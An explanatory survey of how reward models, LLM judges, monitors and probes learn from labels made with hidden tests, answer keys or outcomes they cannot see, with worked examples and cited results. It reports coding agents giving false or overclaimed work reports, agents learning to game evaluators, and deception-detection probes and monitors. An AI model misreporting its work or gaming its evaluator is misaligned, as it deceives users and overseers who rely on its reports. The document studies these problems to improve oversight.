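# Training AI evaluators on labels made with information they will not have

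## Overseers who know more than the evaluators they train

AI developers often train one model to judge another's work because people cannot check all of it themselves. The judging model learns from examples that someone has labeled as good or bad, true or false, or safe or unsafe. The labeler often has help that the judging model won't have, such as an answer key, a search engine or a record of how things turned out. This difference limits what the judging model can learn and can leave it with errors that are hard to notice from its scores alone.

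Suppose someone asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to fix a login bug. The agent reports that the bug is gone and everything else still works. A labeller has a set of tests for this bug that the agent never saw. She runs them on the agent's code, one fails, and she marks the report false. She labels many other reports the same way. A developer then trains a second model to predict her labels from the reports alone. After training, this model scores reports on new tasks, for which nobody has written hidden tests.

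Coding agents are commonly trained with hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a set-up in which each task comes with a snapshot of the code, a written statement of the problem, a reference fix and the tests. Some tests fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair; the rest already pass and must keep passing. A repair that meets both conditions earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. These rewards can be wrong. A test may require the exact wording of an error message that the original programmers chose, so a good repair fails because the agent had no way to learn that wording. A bad repair can also pass if the tests are weak.

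Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built the real system closest to the one in the story, though theirs reads more than a report. In *SWE-RM*, they ran agents on programming tasks, labelled each attempt by running the tests, and trained a model to answer YES or NO after reading the whole trajectory, which includes what the agent wrote, what it ran and what came back. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it falls between 0 and 1. The model doesn't run tests itself, which is useful because good tests are scarce outside benchmarks.

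An evaluator that reads only the agent's closing report has less information, and these reports are not very reliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

### The evaluators and their scores

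A *reward model* takes a task and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers often train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses, and training pushes that response's score above the other's. Others train on right-or-wrong labels, as Shum and colleagues did. Because a score alone includes no reasons, some reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique or a list of criteria before giving a verdict. These overlap with LLM judges, which are language models that assess responses in words. A judge may work from a prompt alone, but many developers now train their judges on labels too.

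A single verdict gives little information about a long piece of reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that takes a problem and a solution and judges whether the final answer is correct. A *process reward model* takes the same input and judges each step as well as the whole solution. It can therefore identify the step where an argument fails, but someone has to supply a label for each step.

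A *monitor* watches another model at work and flags problems. One common design, the text monitor, uses a second language model to read the first model's inputs and outputs. A *probe* is a small classifier that instead reads the first model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, σ is the function that converts the sum, and training fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. Because the model has already computed h, running a probe adds almost no computation. Companies attach monitors of some kind to their most capable models as standard practice, according to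 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and probes appeal to them because text monitors are slower and more expensive.

Compilers, unit tests and proof checkers apply fixed rules rather than learned ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such programs symbolic verifiers to distinguish them from learned verifiers. Symbolic verifiers come up often in this subject because they make good labellers.

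How a score is used matters as much as how the evaluator produced it. A system may use a monitor's score to stop an answer halfway or call in a human, and a reward model's score to pick the best of several attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used one scoring model to choose among eight attempts at a programming task, to stop early when further attempts were not worth making, and to select past work for training new agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent produces many attempts, the evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that developers can also change a system without changing its weights, by using scores to rewrite its instructions, examples and tools.

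Reinforcement learning is the most demanding of these uses. Shum and colleagues compared two evaluators that were about equally good at picking the best attempt, raising the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The agent improved smoothly when one evaluator supplied the reward, but training became unstable and eventually collapsed when the other did. The failing evaluator was worse at telling good attempts from bad across the whole range, and its confidence matched its accuracy poorly. Neither fault had shown when the evaluators only had to pick the best attempt. The evaluator also scores the agent repeatedly during training, so any error in the agent's favour gives it many chances to earn undeserved reward.

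### Privileged information

*Privileged information* is available when someone makes the labels or trains the model, but not when the model is in use. The term goes back to Vapnik and Vashist's work on statistical learning, well before language models. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical image classifier whose developers can consult biopsies while they train it, but which has only the image when used in a screening clinic. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical example from online shopping. Whether a customer clicked on a product is strong evidence of whether she will buy it, but the shop has to make its prediction before she has had a chance to click.

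The deployed evaluator sees x, only the overseer sees z, and y is the label. The *overseer* is the person, model or program that makes the labels, and the *deployed evaluator* is the trained reward model, judge or monitor, which works without z. In the login case, x is the agent's report, z is the outcome of the hidden tests, and y is the mark, true or false. A label that depends on z is a *privileged label*. Bokov and colleagues point out that privileged information changes how a predictor is learned, but not what it may use afterwards, so the finished evaluator is a function of x alone, however much z went into the training.

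The most familiar kind of z is a reference answer, which the overseer takes as correct. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a program labels each candidate solution by comparing its answer with the reference solution, and the model then learns to judge candidates from the question and the candidate alone. When no single answer is right, z can instead be a rubric, a list of the criteria that matter for that case. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, give a generative reward model good reference rubrics during training and expect it to write its own afterwards.

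Overseers may also have tools, such as code execution in the work of Shum and colleagues. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model use web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers and mark the ones without support. They then trained a probe to predict those marks from activations. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a proof checker that tests every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Their overseer had a formal version of each proof, while the verifier they trained reads only the version in ordinary prose.

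Sometimes the overseer knows more only because they waited to see how the work turned out. Wang and colleagues labelled some of their agents' programming sessions by how much of the agent's code remained when the project accepted the finished change. Nobody could have known this when the agent stopped work, and even afterwards only 4% of the sessions' segments had such a label. The wait is longer in science. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, use citations, reviews and follow-up work to improve an evaluator that must judge a research proposal before any of these exist.

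An overseer may also know how an example was made. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described them, so that a model that reviews code had known bugs to find. Researchers who build lie-detecting probes similarly instruct a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others, then use the instruction as the label. One of the probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines uses this method. When a model deceives its users in earnest, there will be no such instruction to show that it is lying.

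Labels made with evidence the evaluator will not have are often better than labels made without it. *Future-as-Label* (2026) argues for learning from real events because they bring in new evidence, whereas a judge that only rereads what the evaluated model saw can pass its own biases on as labels. Hidden tests likewise add a fact to the login bug's label that the labeller could not have learned by reading the report more carefully.

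### Teachers and students

Much of this research speaks of a *teacher* and a *student*. *Distillation* means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. With privileged information the teacher works from x and z and the student from x alone. Provodin and colleagues describe a standard recipe in two stages. The teacher first learns to predict y from x and z together. The student then learns from x, with a training error that mixes two parts:

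(1 − λ) × (error against the label y) + λ × (error against the teacher's probabilities)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student follows the teacher. A teacher's probabilities can carry more information than a label, since 55% and 99% both round to "true". Researchers disagree about whether students benefit from this extra information, and Provodin and colleagues doubt that they do.

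In the login case, the labeller is the teacher, and she passes on only a single mark per report. Other teachers pass on much more. Chen and colleagues have their reward model write an evaluation without the reference rubric, then reread it with the rubric in view. Training strengthens the words that the rubric makes more likely. In Fan and colleagues' method, the teacher reviews the student's mistakes in hindsight and edits the written rubrics, rules and notes that the student works from, without changing the model's weights. A screening step rejects any edit that reveals the outcome.

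### Two situations that look similar

An overseer knowing more than the evaluator is a different problem from an agent knowing more than its overseer. An agent's own record shows every file it has opened, while its user may read only the final reply. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look into every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the reply either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. A user who labelled these replies just by reading them would get many labels wrong, and an evaluator trained on those labels would learn the user's mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave their own judge, a language model, a list of the files that had and had not reached the agent. A well-informed overseer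 can label the replies correctly, but the evaluator then has to reproduce those labels with less information.

Both situations can arise in a single case. The labeller has hidden tests that the agent cannot see, and the agent may have information about a shortcut in its code that the tests miss.

The other source of confusion is ordinary distillation, in which a large model trains a small one on the same inputs. In *MIRA* (2026), a frontier model scores samples of training text, and small models learn to give similar scores because the large one would cost too much to run over tens of millions of records. The teacher is more capable than its students, but it has no z. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) deliberately withholds z from its teacher. The teacher has to write rubrics from the task alone, as the student will, on the grounds that a student can reproduce only what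 its own input supports.

If the small scorer were as capable as its teacher, the gap between them could close, but the reader of reports would still not have run the tests, however capable it was.

Some kinds of z are easier to do without than others. A written proof may contain everything needed to judge each step, so a verifier trained on Lean's labels might eventually judge proofs well without Lean. But a report that the login bug is fixed can read the same whether the tests passed or failed. In that case, the evaluator can only go by how often such reports have been true, and an agent trained on its scores may learn to write them without fixing the bug.

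When do labels made with z transfer, meaning that the evaluator judges well from x alone? And when do they leave a *blind spot*, a recognisable class of inputs on which the evaluator errs in a consistent direction?

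## What the evaluator can learn at best

Suppose the developer has unlimited correct labels, and the evaluator can learn any rule that turns x, the part of the case it sees, into a score. Even then, the best the evaluator can do is give each case the average label of all the cases that look the same to it.

To see why, take every report with the same x. A share m of them are true, with label 1, and the rest are false, with label 0. The evaluator can't tell these reports apart, so it gives them all one score, q. If training penalises the squared difference between score and label, the average penalty is

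m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m)

Setting q = m removes the first term on the right. The second term doesn't contain q, so no score can reduce it.

A loss is *proper* if it is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability is the true one. Squared error and log loss, which is −log of the probability the evaluator gave to the actual label, are both proper. Training with either leads the evaluator to m. The same holds for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a least-squares fit to such ratings converges to their average over everything that affected them but was not available to the model.

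Richer labels don't raise this ceiling. An overseer could pass on her probabilities instead of a bare mark, as teachers do in distillation. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, work out what the student should then aim for. Among all predictors that use x alone, the one closest on average to the teacher is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the possible values of z

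This is the teacher's own prediction, averaged over everything that z might have been given x. (They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

### A thousand reports

Suppose the labeller in the login story has run hidden tests to check 1,000 reports, and the evaluator can tell the reports apart only by their style. Half are detailed and half are terse, and the detailed ones are true more often.

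| Style | True | False | Best score | Squared error | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 400 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| Terse | 200 | 300 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.97 bits |
| All reports | 600 | 400 | – | 0.20 | 0.85 bits |

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a group in which a share m is true, the uncertainty is −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m). This is also the lowest average log loss that any score can reach for the group.

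An evaluator that ignored the reports would score everything 0.6, with a squared error of 0.24 and 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Judging by the reports' style reduces these to 0.20 and 0.85 bits. The labeller has the test results, so both are zero for her.

More labels would hardly reduce the evaluator's error. With 500 detailed reports, its estimate of 0.8 will typically be off by about 0.018, which adds roughly 0.0003 to a squared error of 0.16. With a hundred times as many reports, the estimate would typically be off by only about 0.002, but the squared error would still be about 0.16.

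The scores are also perfectly calibrated, so 80% of the reports that score 0.8 are true. If a developer accepts every report that scores above 0.5, she still accepts 100 false reports and rejects 200 true ones, and checking only for calibration would not reveal the problem. These figures are for an agent that has not yet trained against the scores, since such training can change how often a detailed report is true.

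The size of the gap between labeller and evaluator has a name, the *conditional mutual information* of y and z given x:

I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

Here H(y | x) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once x is known, and H(y | x, z) is the average uncertainty that remains once z is known too. The difference is the number of bits z adds about the label beyond what x provides, which in the example is 0.85 − 0 = 0.85 bits. It is also the amount by which the best achievable log loss falls when a predictor has z as well as x.

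Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, call a training-only feature z privileged only if I(y; z | x) is above zero. They point out that z can meet this condition and still be independent of x. A model that tried to guess z from x would then learn nothing.

The quantity measures how well someone can predict the labels, which may differ from the truth. Collier and colleagues imagine an annotator who labels at random. If such annotators tossed a coin for 30% of the login labels, the average label would fall from 0.8 to 0.71 for detailed reports and rise from 0.4 to 0.43 for terse ones. Knowing who made each label would then help predict it, so the annotator's identity would count as privileged information, even though it has no bearing on whether anyone fixed the bug.

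A large gap also does not mean that z is worth much in training. Bokov and colleagues distinguish the potential benefit of privileged information from the benefit realised. They measure the potential by comparing a predictor that always has z with one that never has it. A large gap between them leaves room for improvement, but a predictor trained with z and deployed without it may keep all, some or none of the advantage.

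### Missing information and missing computation

No evaluator that sees only style, however capable, could recover the 0.85 bits, because reports that look the same to it have opposite labels. An answer key for a maths problem is different because the problem already determines its answer. For a judge with unlimited time, the key adds nothing and I(y; z | x) is zero, so the key isn't privileged under the definition of Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues. Yet a judge that can't solve the problem would do far better with the key.

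Shannon's theory of information, from which these quantities come, does not account for the computation needed to get from x to y. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with an intercepted message in code. The encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but only the decrypted message is useful to someone who has to read it.

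Their remedy is to name the set of predictors that an observer can actually use. They call this set V and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach:

H_V(y | x) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label after seeing x. (Strictly the minimum is an infimum, a limit that V may approach without reaching.) If V contains every possible function, H_V is the ordinary H. Adding predictors to V can lower H_V or leave it alone, but can never raise it.

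This makes the distinction between the two kinds of gap exact. Where z settles the label, as hidden tests and answer keys do, the evaluator's remaining uncertainty splits into two parts:

H_V(y | x) = H(y | x) + [H_V(y | x) − H(y | x)]

H(y | x) is the *missing information*. It depends on what the evaluator sees but not on V. The part in brackets is the *missing computation*, and it shrinks as V grows. A judge that sees correct and incorrect solutions equally often and can't tell them apart has one bit of uncertainty, all of it missing computation.

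Most real gaps combine missing information with missing computation. Suppose the evaluator now reads the full wording of the 500 detailed reports, and 50 of the 100 false ones contradict themselves in a way that only a strong reader would notice. A weak reader still scores all 500 at 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per report. A strong reader scores those 50 at 0 and the other 450 at 0.89, which leaves an average of 0.45 bits per report. If the wording holds no further clues, 0.45 bits of the weak reader's uncertainty come from missing information and the other 0.27 from missing computation.

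A developer can measure how much z would help a given kind of evaluator. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to H_V(y | x) − H_V(y | x, z), the bounded counterpart of the Shannon information I(y; z | x). The paper estimates this difference by training one predictor on x and another on x and z, then subtracting the second predictor's loss from the first's. It studies what language models encode about grammar, but the same method applies to a maths judge with and without its key. Checking an answer against the key is easy, so the key could give a weak judge close to one bit, even though the Shannon information is zero.

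This subtraction doesn't show which kind of gap the developer has. If a larger model closes part of the gap, that part was due to missing computation, provided both models had enough training data. This condition matters because H_V describes the best predictor in V, which training on few labels may not find. Any gap that remains with the largest model could still be of either kind. To show that information is missing, the developer needs two cases with the same x and different labels, or good reason to think they could occur. Such pairs are easy to imagine when an agent claims that it saved a file.

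Missing computation can also be permanent in practice. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string has only k bits of Shannon entropy, but the paper proves that an observer limited to polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation, faces almost n bits of uncertainty. A bigger model would not help much. Most maths problems are nothing like this, but even when x settles the label, there is no guarantee that some future evaluator will work it out.

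The theory also explains how a probe can do well even though it is about as weak as a predictor can be. The model computes the activations from the text by a fixed calculation, so they hold no more Shannon information about the label than the text does. But they can hold much more *usable* information, because the model has already done the difficult computation. A probe may therefore lack a third kind of information, which the model has computed but not in a form that a weighted sum can read.

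### Four hard cases

A biography gives an obscure chemist's date of birth, and an overseer checks it by web search. On a literal reading of the definitions, the gap between the evaluator and the overseer is one of computation, even though nobody can work out a birth date from a name by thinking, which suggests missing information. If V contains every function, one of them maps every name to a birth date, and that function gives the correct label when only one person has the name. Calling the gap computational is of little use to a developer whose model has never seen the date.

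She needs to know whether training left the date in the model's weights. If it did, a better prompt or more training might bring it out; otherwise, the model needs a source to consult. The classification therefore depends on the evaluator, and one model might be able to predict a label that another of the same size can't. The definitions of Finzi and colleagues help here because they count the length of the predicting program as well as its errors. A date within a span of fifty years takes about 14 bits to store, while one true-or-false label about it carries at most one bit of information. A program that has to be short will leave out dates that few examples depend on.

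A patient's later outcome is a clearer case of missing information. An overseer who labels medical records by whether the patient returned to hospital within a year knows about infections, falls and missed doses that happened after the record was written. Two patients with the same record can have different outcomes, so the evaluator can at best give the correct risk of a return to hospital. Some of the gap may still come from limited computation, if a stronger model can find signs in a scan that a weaker one overlooks. Even a complete record of the patient's body might not be enough to predict the outcome. Finzi and colleagues note that a bounded observer can't predict a chaotic system precisely over long periods, even when simple rules govern it, though it may learn how often each kind of outcome occurs.

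It is harder to say whether a writer's private intention is missing from the text or only hard to infer from it. Suppose people send messages and then tell the overseer whether they meant to mislead. An honest person or a liar could write "I'll be there by nine", and rereading the sentence won't show which one did. A long correspondence contains more evidence, which a better reader could use. If the writer is an AI model, a probe has access to something closer to the intention itself, and the gap may become one of computation rather than information. But people don't always know what they intended, and some may not have intended anything definite, so the average label describes what writers report about themselves.

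If a proof spells out every step but only a stronger model can check it, a weaker evaluator seems to lack only computation. A developer who has to deploy the weaker model this year still has a gap between the evaluator and the overseer, and it may be as wide as any other. The evaluator may also lack information if the written proof is ambiguous. For example, a proof in ordinary prose might allow two formal readings, one valid and one not. If the overseer checked a formal version that the evaluator never sees, the label depends on which reading that version used, and the evaluator doesn't have that information.

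### When the labels are preferences

Reward models that learn from comparisons instead of true-or-false labels usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and models the probability that response a is chosen over response b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which also turns a probe's sum into a probability. Training fits the scores to the observed choices.

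Siththaranjan and colleagues ask what these scores become when the choices depend on something the reward model can't see, which they call *hidden context*. It includes z and the labeller's identity, mood and instructions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds the rubric she worked from.

The answer comes from the theory of voting. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons that a wins against b, averaged over the hidden context, with ties counted as half. The *Borda count* of a is its average share of wins against all the responses in the pool A, including a tie with itself:

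BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b), summed over every b in A

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses in this order, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a free choice of score for each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that works for any distribution of responses. When training has finished, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, must match the actual one, because otherwise a small change in the response's score, r(a), would lower the loss. Raising r(a) raises the predicted win rate, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

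This order can differ from the order of average utility, where *utility* is how good a response is given the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a three-option example, and their numbers fit the login bug well. Suppose an agent can offer a full repair, a workaround or no change. The best choice depends on a fault elsewhere in the code, which the overseer's tests reveal but the reward model can't see.

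| Hidden state | Share of cases | Full repair | Workaround | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other fault | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Minor fault | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Serious fault | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | – | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | – | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The full repair beats each of the others in 60% of cases, so its count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57. The workaround loses to the repair in 60% of cases but beats no change in 90%, so its count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60, and the reward model ranks it first. Yet the full repair has more than twice the workaround's average utility, and most overseers would choose the repair if they compared only those two. The comparisons show that the repair won, but not that it won by seven points.

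The result also depends on which responses people compared. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a version of the count that weights each rival by its share of the pool. With these numbers, the workaround overtakes the repair once "no change" makes up more than a quarter of the pool. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models make this a practical problem by producing many paraphrases of one answer. Each paraphrase increases that answer's share and can change the other answers' scores, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

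More comparisons of the same kind don't always help. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option a is always worth 0. Option b is worth 3 or −1 with equal chance in one world, and 1 or −3 in another. Its average is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, but b wins exactly half the time in both, so no method can distinguish the two worlds from comparisons alone. When the hidden context is the annotator, it helps to collect two comparisons from each annotator instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which this reveals the mix of preferences in the population under fairly mild conditions.

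Sometimes hidden context does not harm the ranking. If every response is either right or wrong, with utility 1 or 0, a's win rate against b is ½ + ½(m_a − m_b), where m_a and m_b are the chances that a and b are right. The Borda order therefore ranks responses by their chance of being right. A reward model trained on comparisons between login reports would still rank detailed ones above terse ones, as it would with true-or-false labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result when hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every option.

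They also tested a case where the values do conflict. They used a public set of chatbot response pairs, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard so that a prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. Then they measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% for one trained on both.

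The comparisons showed signs of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, though no label recorded which standard it was based on. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a second kind of reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response, so that it can represent disagreement. The visible text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

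## When extra information improves training

An evaluator trained on unlimited labels can at best predict the average label for cases that look alike to it. An evaluator trained on only a few hundred may predict that average much less accurately, and privileged information might help it get closer. Researchers have studied this possibility since 2009, mostly with image classifiers and product rankings.

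In the login story, the hidden tests affected training only through the labels. The methods in this line of research also use z itself during training.

### Marking the hard examples

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, based their idea on how human teachers give explanations, comments and comparisons along with the right answers. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, retell one of their examples. A developer wants to predict how a patient will be doing three months after surgery, using only what doctors know beforehand. The records of past patients also cover the operation and the recovery. If a patient with good prospects did badly because of an infection recorded there, the infection accounts for the exception, and the prediction rule doesn't have to change to fit it.

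Vapnik and Vashist built this idea into the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0. Their version is called SVM+, and Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, explain how it works. An ordinary SVM tries to keep every training example on the correct side of the boundary and at some distance from it. That is rarely possible, so each example i gets a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, training minimises

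½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin around the boundary, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. With N examples and d features, training has to estimate N slacks as well as the d + 1 numbers that define the boundary. If an oracle supplied the slacks, training would only have to find the boundary. The classifier would then approach the best one at a rate of 1/N instead of 1/√N, so 100 examples could bring it as close as 10,000 would without the oracle.

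There is no such oracle, so SVM+ estimates each slack from z:

ξᵢ = w*·zᵢ + b*

Training fits w, b, w* and b* together by minimising the same total with these slacks, plus a penalty on ‖w*‖² that keeps the slack rule simple. The developer then discards w* and b* and keeps the boundary, which needs only x.

In effect, z helps determine how much each example counts. Sharoni and Sabato cite a proof that a developer can reproduce any SVM+ solution just by weighting the training examples. The method therefore depends on examples being similarly easy or hard to classify from z and from x, an assumption Sharmanska and colleagues state explicitly.

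That assumption fails for the login reports. With the test results, every report is equally easy to judge, including the well-written false ones that would fool a reader without the results. A note that one of the tests sometimes fails at random would be more useful, because it would identify unreliable labels.

### A teacher that sees only the hidden features

A developer can also train a separate model on z and use it to teach the evaluator. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, call their version *generalised distillation*. It follows the usual two stages of distillation, except that the teacher learns to predict y from z alone.

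In their example, x is an image of a biopsy, z is the cancer specialist's written report, and y records whether the tissue is cancerous. Pixels can depict anything, whereas the report uses a small specialised vocabulary, so a simple teacher could learn from few cases. The argument compares two bounds on the student's error, leaving out constants:

- learning from labels: c_S/√n + e_S
- learning from the teacher: (c_S + c_T)/n^α + e_T + e_L

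Here n is the number of examples, c_S and c_T measure the flexibility of the student and the teacher, and α lies between ½ and 1. The other terms are errors that more data can't remove. The errors e_S and e_T come from the limits of the student and the teacher, and e_L comes from the student's inability to copy the teacher. A teacher helps most when it is simple, α is well above ½, and e_L is small. If the teacher relies on facts that x doesn't reveal, e_L will be large.

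Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four simulations, each with 200 training examples and 50 visible features. The table gives accuracy on new cases.

| What z contained | Teacher, using z | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, when labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that matter, the same in every case | 98% | 89% | 97% |
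| Clean copies of features that the student sees with noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, different in every case | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first two simulations, the student could learn to compute z from x, and the teacher's probabilities helped it do so from few examples. In the third, the student couldn't remove the noise from its own inputs, and the two-point improvement was not statistically significant. In the fourth, x didn't indicate which three features mattered in a given case. The teachers in the last two simulations were accurate, but the student could learn almost nothing from them.

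Tests on real images gave similar results. A teacher that saw full-size handwritten digits helped a student that saw shrunken ones, though the benefit faded as the number of examples grew. In another test the student saw noisy colour photographs, of which only 300 had labels. The teacher didn't help when the student learned from those 300 alone, but it did when it also supplied probabilities for the rest of the 50,000 training images.

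### A teacher that sees everything

*Privileged features distillation* gives the teacher both x and z. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues explain its benefit with a linear model:

y = x·w + u·v + ε

The student sees x but not u, and ε is noise with variance σ². The features in x and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the hidden part u·v has variance ‖v‖². The developer has n labelled cases and m unlabelled ones, and she knows z = u for all of them.

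She first fits the teacher to the n labels using x and z. The teacher then predicts y for all n + m cases, and she fits the student to these predictions using x alone. The first theorem compares the student's average squared error in estimating w with that of an ordinary regression on the labels. With d visible features, and ignoring constants and a small cross term, the errors are

- ordinary regression: d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/n
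- with the teacher: dσ²/n + d‖v‖²/(n + m)

Ordinary regression has to treat the hidden part as noise and can average it out only over the labelled cases. Because the teacher can account for the hidden part, the student can average it out over all the cases, including the unlabelled ones.

Suppose there are 10 visible features, the noise has variance 1, the hidden part has variance 9, and the developer has 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled cases. Ordinary regression estimates w with an error of 10 × 10/100 = 1.0. Using the teacher reduces the error to 10 × 1/100 + 10 × 9/1,000 = 0.19. Ordinary regression would need about 526 labels to match that.

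Predictions improve much less. Even someone who knew w exactly would have a squared error of 10 when predicting y from x, because neither the noise nor the hidden part is visible. The teacher removes most of the error above 10, so the total falls from about 11 to 10.19.

If m is zero, the two formulas are the same, and so are the two fits. The teacher's least-squares errors on the training cases are uncorrelated with every feature in x, so replacing the labels with its predictions doesn't change the student's weights. Provodin and colleagues likewise find no gain in this setting without unlabelled data.

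For the login evaluator, an unlabelled case with a known z would be a report that nobody had marked but whose tests had run. The test results determine the mark, so the teacher would only be producing more labels. Those labels are useful, but the developer could get them without a teacher by copying the test results.

### Why the best hidden feature may not make the best teacher

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of search results. They hid the features that correlated most strongly with the label and made the labels rare and noisy, like purchases in a shop's records. The scores below measure how well each model placed relevant results among the first eight, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

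| Training | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher sees x | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher sees z | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Teacher sees x and z | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

The teacher given all the features produced the best student each time. On Istella and Web30k, a teacher given only the hidden features, z, produced a worse student than training without a teacher, because z alone was not enough for good predictions. If z is also independent of x, that teacher's predictions are pure noise to the student.

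For each model, Yang and colleagues picked the best of 100 rounds of training by its score on the test data, which isn't possible in real use. This raises every score in the table, but it also keeps overfitting in later rounds from lowering the score of the model without a teacher.

They also trained models to rank products by how likely Amazon's customers were to buy them. The hidden features were the product's position in the original results, whether the customer clicked on it, and whether she added it to her cart. Scores are relative to a model trained without a teacher.

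| Hidden feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Add to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The add-to-cart teacher scored highest of the three teachers, but its student scored lowest of the three students. The students' scores differ by less than 0.01, which is weak evidence for ranking them. The results show much more clearly that most of the teachers' advantage did not carry over to the students. The click teacher more than doubled the baseline score, while its student improved on the baseline by 8%. A simpler method, which trained a model to predict clicks and then retrained it on purchases, did almost as well, at 1.077. Learning from all three teachers at once gave the best result, 1.112.

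A controlled experiment supports the idea that a hidden feature can be too predictive. On the Yahoo data, Yang and colleagues made all the real features visible and added one artificial hidden feature, whose link to the label they could adjust. As the link grew stronger, the student improved at first and then got worse. At the extreme, the hidden feature was identical to the label, so the teacher could only repeat the label, including its random noise, and its predictions varied as much as the labels did. With a less predictive hidden feature, the teacher averages out some of that noise.

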